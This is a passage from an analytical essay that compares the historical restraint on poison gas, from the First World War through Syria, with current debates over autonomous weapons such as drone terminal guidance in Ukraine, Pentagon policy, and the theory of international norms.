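| 1916 | 636,146 | 6,698 | 1.1% | 1,123 |
| 1917 | 727,022 | 52,452 | 7.2% | 1,796 |
| 1918 | 768,603 | 113,764 | 15% | 2,673 |

The figures count admissions to medical units, so the gas columns omit men who died in the field, and the 1915 row also omits the Canadians gassed at Ypres. The jump after 1916 came from mustard gas, which Germany introduced in July 1917. It burns the skin and lingers on the ground, so a mask gives only partial protection. It killed fewer than 2% of the British soldiers it injured.

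SIPRI uses a rough pre-war American estimate of 1.3 million gas casualties across all armies, compared with about 10 million from high explosive and another 10 million from small arms. Gas therefore caused about 6% of the total. It killed roughly 90,000 people, some 56,000 of them Russian.

Between the wars, advocates of gas argued that it was humane because few of those gassed had died. The Trench, a blog on chemical disarmament, cites a 1935 American article which claimed that 24% of US soldiers hit by shrapnel or bullets had died, against 2% of those gassed. Gas nevertheless remained unpopular with the public, and officers still associated it with dishonour. If people had been judging weapons by how often they kill, gas should have had a better reputation.

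The scale on which armies used gas in 1918 counts against the claim that it was simply useless. By July, gas shells made up half of a typical German divisional ammunition dump, and the British and American armies wanted 20 to 30% of their future artillery ammunition to be gas. Before and during the German offensive that March, German gunners fired some two and a half million gas shells, using mustard to seal off the flanks and shorter-lived agents on the sectors that infantry would attack. Two British official historians nevertheless concluded that gas "made war uncomfortable, to no purpose". Gas probably did not decide the war, but few people in 1918 doubted that armies would use it in the next one.

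### A promise that each victim had to enforce

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had no inspectors, no procedure for investigating complaints and no penalties. France, the first state to ratify it, reserved the right to retaliate in kind when it did so in 1926. Most governments made similar reservations, so in practice the penalty for using gas was whatever retaliation the victim could inflict.

This arrangement gave every government a lawful reason to hold gas, and a stockpile for retaliation looks much like one for attack. At the end of 1939 each major belligerent suspected its enemies of being ready to start a gas war, though none was. These suspicions led them all to build up stocks they might not otherwise have built.

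Japan and the United States, which later fought in the Pacific, were not bound by the Protocol because neither had ratified it. According to *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II*, the US army's Chemical Warfare Service worked with allies in Congress, the American Chemical Society and veterans' groups to stop the Senate from ratifying it. General Amos Fries, who headed the service, regarded disarmament as a communist plot.

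### Ethiopia and China

Italy ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1928 without reservation, and Ethiopia ratified it about a month before the first reports of gas attacks there. In December 1935 Italian aircraft dropped tear gas on Ethiopian troops near the Eritrean frontier, and by the end of the month they were dropping mustard bombs. Neither had much effect, because soldiers learned to scatter and keep clear of the bomb fragments. From late January 1936 the Italians sprayed mustard gas from formations of up to eighteen aircraft, which left no fragments and covered too much ground for people to escape. By March some ambulance units were treating a hundred or more gas cases a day.

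The Italians used the spray to protect the flanks of their columns, to make the communications centre of Korem untenable and to turn Ethiopian retreats into routs. Soviet writers attributed 15,000 of about 50,000 Ethiopian army casualties to gas. SIPRI thinks gas probably shortened the war without changing the outcome. Ethiopian troops had no protective clothing and nothing to retaliate with.

Italy at first denied using gas. It then argued at the League of Nations that the Protocol did not forbid gas as a reprisal for other illegal acts, and it accused Ethiopians of mutilating prisoners. Even the usual reservation would not have covered this, since it freed a state to use gas only against an enemy that had itself broken the Protocol. But like the Cologne Gazette in 1915, Italy was claiming an exception to the rule rather than rejecting it.

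Japan secretly began making gas in 1929 on an island in Hiroshima prefecture, according to *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*. Its army used irritant smoke on a large scale in China. In one engagement in July 1938, it placed some 18,000 smoke candles along nine kilometres of front to cover an infantry assault. It also used lethal agents. In October 1941, Chinese troops retook the city of Ichang and advanced towards the ridge beyond it, barefoot or in straw sandals and without masks. Japanese guns and aircraft hit them with a mixture of mustard and lewisite, another blister agent. China reported 1,600 gas casualties, 600 of them fatal.

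After the war, Japanese officers freely admitted using irritants, which they said were legal because they caused neither death nor permanent injury. They denied using anything more harmful, though the approaching war crimes trials gave them good reason to do so. China had presented its evidence to the League of Nations in 1937 and 1938, but the attacks continued. The Tokyo tribunal heard a little about the attacks but never held anyone responsible for them.

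Two Japanese orders, issued a year apart, come close to an experiment. According to Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005), a post on a history blog, Emperor Hirohito approved a request in July 1940 to let the commander in southern China use gas. In July 1941, when the army moved into the southern part of French Indochina, the army chief of staff explicitly prohibited its use. The post attributes the prohibition to the high command's fear of using gas on Western nations that could retaliate. This motive is an inference, but the main alternatives fit badly, because the likely enemy had changed over that year while Japan's legal position and its army's opinion of gas had not.

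### The threat of a reply

Allied leaders explicitly threatened to retaliate. In May 1942 Churchill promised that if Germany gassed the Soviet army, Britain would use its air power to spread gas across military targets in Germany. In June 1943 Roosevelt pledged that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies used it first, and promised full and swift retaliation if the Axis used it on any of the Allies. The Allies also planned to answer any German use of gas against the Normandy landings with two raids on German cities within 48 hours, each by 400 bombers carrying only gas.

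Germany had the most to gain from using gas during the Normandy landings. The American general Omar Bradley later wrote that even a light sprinkling of lingering gas on Omaha Beach would have made the Allies lose their foothold. Hermann Ochsner, who commanded Germany's chemical troops, also thought gas would have worked there. But the Allies controlled the air, and Germany had too few gas masks to protect its civilians from retaliation. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, testified at Nuremberg that sensible army officers considered gas warfare "utterly insane" for this reason.

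The Germans also wrongly believed that the Allies had nerve agents. They had discovered tabun and sarin themselves and assumed that the Allies had made similar discoveries. When American publications stopped mentioning insecticide research, German intelligence concluded that the United States was hiding work on nerve agents. In fact the Americans were hiding the development of DDT. The Allies had no firm knowledge of the nerve agents until they captured tabun weapons in April 1945. An inspection system that gave Germany an accurate picture of Allied stocks might have weakened its restraint, so more transparency may not always help a ban.

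Fear of escalation also made governments careful about accidents. After a Polish mustard-gas charge injured German engineers at a bridge near Jaslo in September 1939, the German command flew in three investigators, who judged that the Polish high command had not ordered its use. Germany did not respond with gas. Germany kept its chemical stocks inside its own borders so that no desperate field commander could use them, and in 1944 Japan withdrew its forward stocks in the Pacific.

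The threat of retaliation deters only if someone is willing to carry it out. In June 1942 Roosevelt warned Japan that if it kept using gas in China, the United States would retaliate as though Japan had attacked Americans. Japan kept using gas, and the United States did not retaliate, even after two American officers inspected Chinese gas casualties near Hengyang in June 1944. A threat made on behalf of a weaker ally deterred much less than one a country made to protect itself.

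Fear of retaliation also does not explain why the United States did not use gas against Japan in 1945. Germany had surrendered, and Japan had little gas and no means of delivering it to American cities. The US Chemical Warfare Service estimated that gas bombing might cause five or ten million Japanese casualties, and General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, reportedly favoured using gas to clear caves on Okinawa.

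### Unready, uninterested or ashamed

Shipping was one reason the United States did not use gas against Japan. In mid-July 1945 planners estimated that the first month of a gas war would require 1,139,000 chemical bombs, but only 248,000 were in the Pacific. Commanders had not wanted to give up cargo space for a weapon they might never use. To use gas in November, the United States would have had to decide in July and ship chemical bombs at the expense of incendiaries, which had already proved effective against Tokyo. The atomic bomb then made the decision unnecessary.

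Unreadiness also explains well why gas was not used in Europe early in the war. Germany began with the largest stock, but it was probably too small for sustained use, and much of the agent had not been loaded into munitions. German troops also did not have enough protective equipment. Unreadiness is a weaker explanation for 1944, when Germany held a six-month supply of chemical weapons, although masks, protective clothing and transport were by then desperately short. It also doesn't explain why countries that expected a gas war did so little to prepare for one.

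In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compares three kinds of warfare that governments had tried to restrain between the wars: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of cities, and gas. Restraint on the first two collapsed early in the war. Legro attributes the difference to organisational culture, meaning each service's settled beliefs about how it wins. The German navy believed in submarine attacks on trade, and the Royal Air Force believed in bombing an enemy's homeland, so each pushed against the limits on its preferred method. Neither country's army thought of gas as its way of fighting. This explains why restraint lasted longer for gas than for the other two, which neither law nor fear of retaliation explains well, since such submarine attacks were also illegal and bombing also risked retaliation.

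German testimony supports Legro. German doctrine relied on speed and left junior commanders to decide how to carry out their orders. Gas required neighbouring units to coordinate closely, slowed the advance and contaminated ground that the army would soon need to cross. Ochsner judged that using gas would have strained supply in Russia to breaking point. Another expert in the German programme wrote that most generals did not understand chemical warfare and did not try to.

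Habit cannot explain where armies used gas. Senior Japanese officers were almost as unenthusiastic about it as their Western counterparts, and thought it was of little use against a sophisticated army. Yet they used it for years in China, where their opponents were poorly equipped.

The documents contain plenty of evidence of stigma against gas. Roosevelt hated it, and until his death in April 1945 American planners assumed that any proposal to use it first would fail. His senior naval adviser, Admiral William Leahy, said that using gas would "violate every Christian ethic I have ever heard of". Hitler, whom British mustard gas had injured in 1918, apparently disliked it as well, although accounts of the last months of the war conflict. Any reluctance he felt about using gas on the battlefield did not extend to the camps, where his government used it to murder enormous numbers of Jews and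 other prisoners.

Opposition to gas weakened among the Allies as the war went on. In September 1944, 23% of Americans in one poll favoured gassing Japanese cities. By June 1945, 40% favoured using gas if it would reduce American casualties. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* connects the change partly with racist propaganda about the Japanese. As early as 1940, when Britain had little more than 1,000 tons of mustard gas, it would quite likely have broken its promise not to use gas first by spraying a German landing force on the beaches.

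In July 1944, when V-1 flying bombs were hitting London, Churchill asked the chiefs of staff for a cold-blooded study of using gas on Germany. He wrote that it was absurd to consider morality when everybody had used gas in the last war, and that the question was simply one of fashion, like the length of women's skirts. The planners advised against it because gas was unlikely to be decisive and would invite retaliation. Eisenhower, the Allied commander in Europe, had already opposed a separate proposal to gas the V-1 launching sites, which would have diverted aircraft from the invasion of France. Churchill was unconvinced but gave way, complaining that he could not stand against "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

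That complaint may be the closest the record comes to comparing the two forces directly. The warriors' influence is better documented. SIPRI calls the legal restraints "virtually irrelevant" as a direct influence on the decision to start a gas war, because the other influences were so strong. It credits the legal restraints with slowing the acceptance of gas as a normal weapon during the 1920s and 1930s, so that armies entered the war with few plans, little training and small stocks. On this reading, stigma had already had most of its effect by 1939. This is plausible but hard to test, because armies would also have been unprepared if they had simply found gas a nuisance.

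### What another weapon would need

Most of the restraint in 1939–1945 depended on the enemy's ability to retaliate against something the would-be user valued. In 1915 the German command accepted the risk of retaliation in kind, which would fall on soldiers at the front, but by 1942 it could fall on Berlin. To deter a weapon's use, a country therefore needs more than the same weapon. It must also be able to hit something the other government values, and that government must believe it would do so.

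The victim also has to recognise the violation. After a British raid on Kassel in October 1943, the Germans assumed from the colours of the corpses that the Royal Air Force had dropped gas, and they began preparing to retaliate. German doctors then found in post-mortems that the bodies contained carbon monoxide from the fires. An autonomous drone may leave no such evidence, so a government could miss a real violation or retaliate for one that never happened.

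Gas was also hard to start using. It needed special troops, clothing, training and shipping, and a government had to expand its factories many months before it wanted the weapons. Heads of government took control of the decision and had time to think about it. In the summer of 1944 Churchill could demand a study, but he could not start using gas immediately. These obstacles would be much weaker for a weapon that ordinary units already carried and could set to a forbidden mode in the middle of a battle.

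The timing of a rule also matters, because restraint came most easily before armies had built their way of fighting around the weapon. Gas was becoming routine in 1918, but the armistice, two decades of condemnation and the generals' indifference reversed that. Navies and air forces, by contrast, kept developing submarines and bombers and planning to use them.

None of these conditions protected people who could not retaliate. Ethiopia and China had the law on their side, medical evidence and a hearing in Geneva, but neither had a credible way to make Italy or Japan stop. Other governments would have had to make sacrifices to restrain them. The League's sanctions against Italy did not halt the invasion, and the United States did not keep its promise to China.

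## How useful autonomous weapons are and how far they are in use

Gas was of little use to an army that fought by manoeuvre, which made it easier to leave in storage. If autonomous weapons were as disappointing, strong armies would lose little by giving them up. Evidence from the wars of 2025 and 2026 suggests, however, that autonomy is useful for steering a drone through its last few hundred metres. There is much less evidence that it is useful for choosing whom to attack, the job that worries campaigners most.

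### What armies have in service

Navies have let software open fire for more than forty years. The Phalanx gun, which American warships began to carry in 1980, can detect an incoming missile, classify it as a threat and shoot it down without waiting for a sailor, who would usually react too slowly. The crew decides when to switch this mode on. Some land-based air defence systems have similar modes. These systems target missiles and aircraft, and their crews defend a ship or a base whose surroundings they know.

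Loitering munitions are small aircraft that circle over an area until they find a target, then dive into it and explode. Israel's Harpy has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s without an operator choosing the particular radar. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 Just Security article, describes the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Radar is unusually easy to target because software can recognise a transmitter from its signal without interpreting an image.

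Russia first used the V2U drone in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack targets while out of radio contact, but how far it really does so is unclear. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later, in urging the Pentagon to experiment faster, the paper says less carefully that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems.

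By far the most common kind of autonomy in Ukraine is terminal guidance. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft carrying explosive, which a pilot flies by watching the picture from its camera. With a terminal guidance module, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and software keeps the drone on it if the radio link fails. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that one such module covers the final 400–500 metres. Trench Art dates the technology's large-scale spread to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and 2026 for the fixed-wing drones that strike further behind the front. According to DroneXL (2026), it was already standard across Ukraine's FPV fleet by October 2025. These drones do not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon because a person still picks every target.

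Ukraine used slightly more autonomy in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, when it attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters. Operators selected groups of targets on their screens. The drones could then correct their course after losing the signal, rank the targets they detected and detonate on impact.

Target-recommendation software proposes what to attack, and people carry out the strike. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender in Gaza to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. American forces have a system called Maven that merges intelligence and helps staff find targets. Just Security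 cites the war in Iran as a case of AI advising on decisions before and after a weapon is fired. Such cases are evidence of how readily officers trust software, but not of whether a drone that chose its own targets would do better than a pilot.

### Masks and jammers

The gas mask made gas less useful, and gas accounted for a much smaller share of British casualties in 1916 than in 1915. Jamming, the main defence against a piloted drone, fills the drone's radio frequencies with noise until the pilot loses the picture or the controls. A drone that needs no radio link is immune to this, so the advantage of autonomy over remote control grows as an enemy jams more. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, found that by mid-2026 Russian jamming had not kept pace with Ukraine's self-guided drones.

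Estimates of the advantage vary. In March 2025 CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that engaged their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, but added that the drones were not very precise. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports lower combat results for one guidance module, the TFL-1, which hit in all ten of its test launches but in only about half of its first 20 uses in battle. With so few uses, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 30% or as high as 70%.

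The module costs under $100, less than a tenth of the price of a typical FPV drone. If an ordinary drone costs 100 units, each hit costs roughly the following.

| Drone | Cost of one drone | Share that hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot steers to the end | 100 | 15% | 667 |
| With module, first combat results | 110 | 50% | 220 |
| With module, CSIS estimate | 110 | 75% | 147 |

The rows may not be strictly comparable, because the 15% probably includes drones lost for any reason, while the combat trial may have counted only drones that came close to a target. But the module is cheap enough to pay for itself if it raises the hit rate from 15% to 16.5%. Its maker claims it raises the rate two to four times, according to UNITED24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian government. Fewer misses also reduce the personnel needed per hit, since a single FPV strike typically takes a team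 of three to six.

Mustard gas could injure soldiers even when they wore gas masks. Engineers similarly responded to jamming by building a weapon that it did not stop. But mustard gas also contaminated ground that the attacking army might need to cross, and a guidance module does not create a similar problem for its user. In this respect, autonomy is more like the gas that armies wanted more of in 1918 than the gas that they neglected in the 1930s.

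Drones can also get around jamming without autonomy. Russia and Ukraine both fly drones connected to the pilot by a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio noise cannot interrupt. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes how Russian developers began fitting Starlink satellite terminals to drones on a large scale, which extended the reach of pilots and let Russia threaten Ukrainian supply lines. A cable limits range and can snag, and a satellite link depends on a foreign company's network. But if such links keep improving, an army could accept a rule requiring a human decision without again losing most of its drones to jamming.

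### Reasons to hold back

Software can steer a drone towards a tank that a pilot has already marked much more easily than it can decide whether a blurred figure is a soldier. The 2025 CSIS study found that software had extended the range at which drones recognise targets in combat from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre. It also noted that the software needs constant updates with new battlefield data because the enemy keeps changing how it hides. Software trained on last month's data may miss a truck under a new kind of screen or mistake another object for a truck.

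Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers, argues against autonomy in close combat from his own mistake. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all placed the enemy in the same spot. Ramos gave the order to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He concludes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but that among civilians and rubble software cannot infer intent as a person can. The episode also supports the case for autonomy, because experienced, well-informed people made the mistake. Ramos accepts that software flagging contradictions in the reports might have helped that day, but he objects to letting it decide.

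Automatic weapons have killed friendly forces too. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the batteries had run largely on automatic and that the army had trained their crews to trust the software. These shootdowns happened in the sky, which Ramos considers a relatively safe setting. US senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary in a June letter that rushing new rules could endanger American troops and their allies.

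Commanders often keep a person involved even when a weapon could operate without one. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks with one another. Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Ukraine deliberately has people choose the targets of its long-range drones, which spend hours over areas where civilians live. Officers who are held responsible for mistakes have good reason to want to keep the final decision, and a rule requiring human control over it would restrict them little in such cases.

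Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, refused early in 2026 to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive said the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* says the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any such model in an autonomous weapon. This is weak evidence about drones, which mostly run much smaller programs built for one task. The most advanced models have also improved since then.

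Cheap defences such as nets over roads, smoke and interceptor drones can stop piloted drones as well as self-guided ones, so they make all drones less useful but leave autonomy's advantage over remote control largely intact. Decoys might fool software more than pilots, though CSIS reported that Ukrainian software was good at detecting decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye.

Like autonomous weapons, gas was unreliable, and at Loos it blew back on the British. Armies could not control the wind, but engineers can correct a recognition program after each batch of failures. Unreliability may therefore restrain the use of autonomous weapons now, but not for long.

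### Would a reply in kind deter anyone?

The threat of a reply in kind restrains an army only if the army expects to be worse off when both sides use a weapon than when neither does. Suppose the first user gains a units a month while it alone has the weapon in action, and the enemy takes m months to reply. From then until the war ends, n months after the first use, the first user loses L a month compared with mutual restraint. Going first pays if

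a × m > L × (n − m)

Masks and protective suits slowed both armies in a gas war, so L was high. If, using invented numbers, a is 10, m is 1, L is 2 and n is 12, the early gain is 10 and the later loss is 22, so a government that expects retaliation will hold back from using gas.

Speed can reverse this result. If fast autonomous attacks end the war after three months, the later loss is only 4 and the side that goes first gains overall. A government that expects a short war therefore has little to fear from a late reply. Software is easier to copy than a chemical industry, which would shorten m and strengthen deterrence, but only if the victim survives long enough to use its copy.

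L, the loss to a side when both use autonomous weapons, may be small, or even negative for one side. An army short of soldiers gains more than its enemy from a weapon that needs fewer people, so it might prefer a war in which both use it. Threatening to reply in kind would not deter such an army.

Large numbers of cheap drones partly encourage restraint, because even a poor state can buy or build them and retaliate in kind. Ethiopia could not do so when Italy used gas against it in 1936. CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. Russia launched some 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, about 170 a day, compared with 222 missiles. Most Shaheds fly to coordinates entered before launch, so these figures don't measure autonomy. But attacks on that scale also encourage the defender to automate its air defences, because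 crews cannot judge every target separately.

There is no sign so far that fear of retaliation has limited either side's use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. But the war is a poor test of deterrence, because the most common technology is terminal guidance, which no rule forbids. Neither government has said what step would provoke retaliation, whereas everyone knew what counted as first use of gas.

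Governments tend to treat a rival's progress as a reason to catch up. CSIS argues that the United States must experiment because Russia is learning from every engagement. In April 2026 the American military approved a new targeting doctrine that gives AI a larger role, according to Amoussou's *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's account of internal documents. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language article from Russian state media, relays more detail from Western press reports. According to Sputnik, people still initiate action under the current rules, but the speed of future wars and the success of America's rivals may require fully autonomous systems. These details are second-hand, and Russian state media gain from presenting the United States as the country heading for full autonomy.

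In 1939, Germany had time to investigate the use of mustard gas at Jaslo and conclude that the Polish high command had not ordered it. Two automatic systems firing at each other would not leave time for such an inquiry. A shared fear of an accidental exchange may restrain states better than the threat of retaliation, since each side would want to avoid the accident even if it were sure of winning.

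### What five governments do

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, governs American autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the original version required officials who wanted to develop such a weapon to pass a demanding senior review or qualify for an exemption. It did not ban autonomous weapons, though many people take the directive for a ban, and it did not require a "human in the loop". The current version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not define "appropriate". Just Security interprets it as not currently authorising any fully autonomous weapon for attack, and knows of no report that the military has deployed one.

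On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Jack Shanahan, a former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense that 90 days was enough for modest changes but too short for a proper overhaul. The deadline passed in early September, and by early December no reliable public report of a new version had appeared, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

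The Pentagon has moved faster on money and organisation. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for the 2027 fiscal year was about $54 billion, some 240 times as much. A request of this size suggests that the Pentagon considers autonomy more than marginal. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November on a new four-star command for drones and other unmanned systems. The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

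Congress may write part of the directive into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would codify the "human judgment" rule and the review process, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses. It would add few other restrictions on autonomous weapons, and it urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

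Russia's government argues that existing law is enough. Its use of the V2U drone suggests that it will test autonomy in combat before writing detailed limits, although most of what outsiders know about the drone comes from Ukraine. Ukraine's military keeps a person choosing targets, but commanders could change that practice without breaking any treaty. Israel developed the Harpy, an early autonomous weapon, and publishes little about its rules. In Gaza, Israeli officers approved the targets, but if the reported figure of 20 seconds per target is right, they had little time to examine the evidence.

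China told diplomats in Geneva in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. It described such weapons so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. China has not fought a war with modern drones, so outsiders cannot compare its statements with its conduct.

### Norms made by practice

The policies above developed alongside the weapons. In the usual account, norms begin with open argument, as campaigners and diplomats persuade governments to accept a shared standard. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, argue that this timing matters because norms also grow out of repeated practice, such as developing, testing and using a weapon, usually out of public view.

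Bode and Huelss distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, such as efficiency, which concern what works well in an organisation. Suppose an army finds that software processes targets faster than its staff can. Officers shorten their reviews to keep the advantage, trainers teach the shorter review, and after a few years it is seen as how a competent unit works. The army can still say that a human controls every attack, but that control now consists of looking at a target for a few seconds and pressing a button. Bode and Huelss expected practices like this to settle what "meaningful human control" means, and warned that this could make a binding treaty harder to agree.

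Some evidence from 2026 fits the argument. In Ukraine, terminal guidance went from an add-on kit to standard equipment within about a year, with little public debate about whether a drone should finish an attack alone. The White House memorandum requires officials to review the American directive every year to take account of what AI can do, so the rule may change to fit the technology. The Gaza reports describe a human check that may have been mainly a formality.

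But a common practice becomes a norm only when people criticise those who depart from it. Almost every army uses radios, but this is not a norm, because nobody thinks it shameful for a unit to do without them. In the Gaza case, speed had become a norm if officers who took ten minutes over a name faced pressure from their superiors to go faster.

The history of chemical weapons is a problem for Bode and Huelss's view that practice shapes norms. Few weapons have become routine as quickly as gas had by 1918, yet public debate over the next two decades reversed the practice. Bode and Huelss could reply that the armistice interrupted the use of gas, whereas armies keep buying autonomous weapons and training with them in peacetime. That is a fair reply, but it implies that public debate can reverse a military practice when the fighting stops.

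Ukraine's long-range drones offer a better test than any past case of Bode and Huelss's claim that practice sets the standard. If software could choose targets reliably and Russia already let its own drones do so, keeping people in charge of that choice would put Ukrainian forces at a measurable disadvantage. If Ukrainian commanders still kept people in charge for years, for reasons they stated publicly, that would be strong evidence against the claim. If they quietly dropped the human decision but went on describing their drones as under human control, that would be the clearest confirmation of it yet.

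## Whether violations have broken the chemical weapons norm

Bode and Huelss argue that armies create norms by repeatedly doing the same thing. If so, armies should also be able to destroy a norm by repeatedly breaking it. Syria's former government used chemical weapons hundreds of times between 2012 and 2019, mostly after it had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans them. Ukraine accuses Russian troops of using irritant gas along the front, and new allegations have come from Sudan and Yemen. Yet no government argues in public that poison gas is an acceptable weapon, and no state has left the convention.

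### Signs of erosion

Counting violations does not distinguish an army that thinks gas is allowed from one that knows it is forbidden and expects to get away with it. Four other signs help to tell them apart: whether violators admit or defend what they did, how other governments respond, whether new users appear, and whether states leave the treaty.

The political scientists Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann use a similar scheme, which Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026) summarise in *Norms*. A robust norm has both validity (people accept it in what they say) and facticity (it guides what they do). They judge both by whether states endorse the norm in treaties and speeches, how third parties react to violations, how far states comply, and how far institutions have incorporated the norm. A norm can lose some of its facticity while keeping its validity.

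In *Things we lost in the fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that disputes over a norm's validity, meaning whether the rule should exist, often weaken it over time. Disputes over application concern whether the rule covers a particular case, such as whether tear gas in a tunnel counts as chemical warfare. These need not harm the norm, because everyone involved takes the rule itself for granted. The book *International Norm Disputes* (2023) found this pattern in a comparison of six cases, including torture, commercial whaling and the slave trade.

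Much of the chemical record fits neither category. Syria's government denied using chlorine as a weapon, rather than arguing that chlorine was exempt or that the ban was out of date. A dispute over facts does not challenge the rule's validity, but it can go on for years while compliance is very poor.

Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, think that scholars pay too much attention to compliance. They re-examine four norms that others had pronounced dead or dying, including the ban on torture and the rule against unrestricted submarine warfare, and find that governments had modified or replaced them or let them become obsolete. They argue that norms survive heavy violation because each is part of a larger structure of related rules. Panke and Petersohn are less optimistic. They find that a norm can die if its challengers are stronger than its defenders, its surroundings are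 changing, and its wording is too precise to be reinterpreted to fit the change. Vague norms in stable surroundings tend to survive strong challenges.

Percy and Sandholtz's argument makes it hard to say how many gas attacks would count as evidence against a norm. But their idea of modification suggests it is more useful to ask whether the ban on chemical weapons might survive but cover less. Armies might come to use chlorine and tear gas despite complaints from governments, while nerve agents remain unthinkable.

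### Yemen, Vietnam and Iraq

Egypt joined the Geneva Protocol in 1928, but in the 1960s its aircraft began dropping gas on royalist villages in Yemen. Red Cross doctors who examined victims in 1967 reported that gas had killed them. The Egyptian government denied it, and the UN never investigated. Hardly any government pressed the matter to the point of harming its own diplomatic interests, so the norm did very badly on the measure of third-party response.

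In the same years American forces in Vietnam openly used large quantities of the tear gas CS, as well as herbicides. The US government maintained that the Geneva Protocol covered neither. In 1969 the UN General Assembly voted by 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, for a resolution that rejected this reading. This was a dispute over how the norm applied, and it ended much as Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's theory would suggest. In 1975 the United States ratified the Protocol and renounced the first use of herbicides and irritants in war, with a few mainly defensive exceptions.

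Iraq did far more damage. It used mustard gas against Iranian troops from 1983 and nerve agents soon afterwards. UN investigators confirmed the use of both in 1984, but the Security Council did not condemn Iraq by name until 1986. The Reagan administration largely played down the attacks, according to a 2013 article from the American Legion, a veterans' organisation. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, which Iranian forces had just taken, and killed several thousand people (a common estimate is 5,000), most of them civilians. The US Senate voted for sanctions that autumn, but they never became law. In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris and reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol in a declaration that did not mention Iraq.

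In July 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, acknowledged that Iraq had used chemical weapons and said that Iran had used them first. No other government since 1945 has come so close to defending the use of lethal gas in war. But Aziz claimed only a right to retaliate in kind, which many states had kept in their reservations to the Geneva Protocol.

Iraq's chemical attacks went unpunished, but they did not break the norm. Governments opened the CWC for signature five years after Halabja. The worst chemical attack of the following decade was by a Japanese sect, Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. In an April 2017 article for the political science site Good Authority, Price called Syria the only open challenge to the norm in more than 25 years. This record is good evidence that the norm is resilient, though its recovery owed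 a lot to two events unrelated to gas, the end of the Cold War and Iraq's defeat in Kuwait.

### Syria from Ghouta to Douma

President Obama said in August 2012 that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line. Activists in Homs reported the first attack that December. On 21 August 2013, days after a UN team had arrived to investigate earlier reports, government forces fired rockets filled with sarin into the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The gas is heavier than air, so it sank into the basements where families were sheltering from ordinary shelling. According to *From Documentation to Accountability* (2026), a statement by the monitoring group Syrian Network for Human Rights, the attack killed 1,144 people and injured nearly 6,000.

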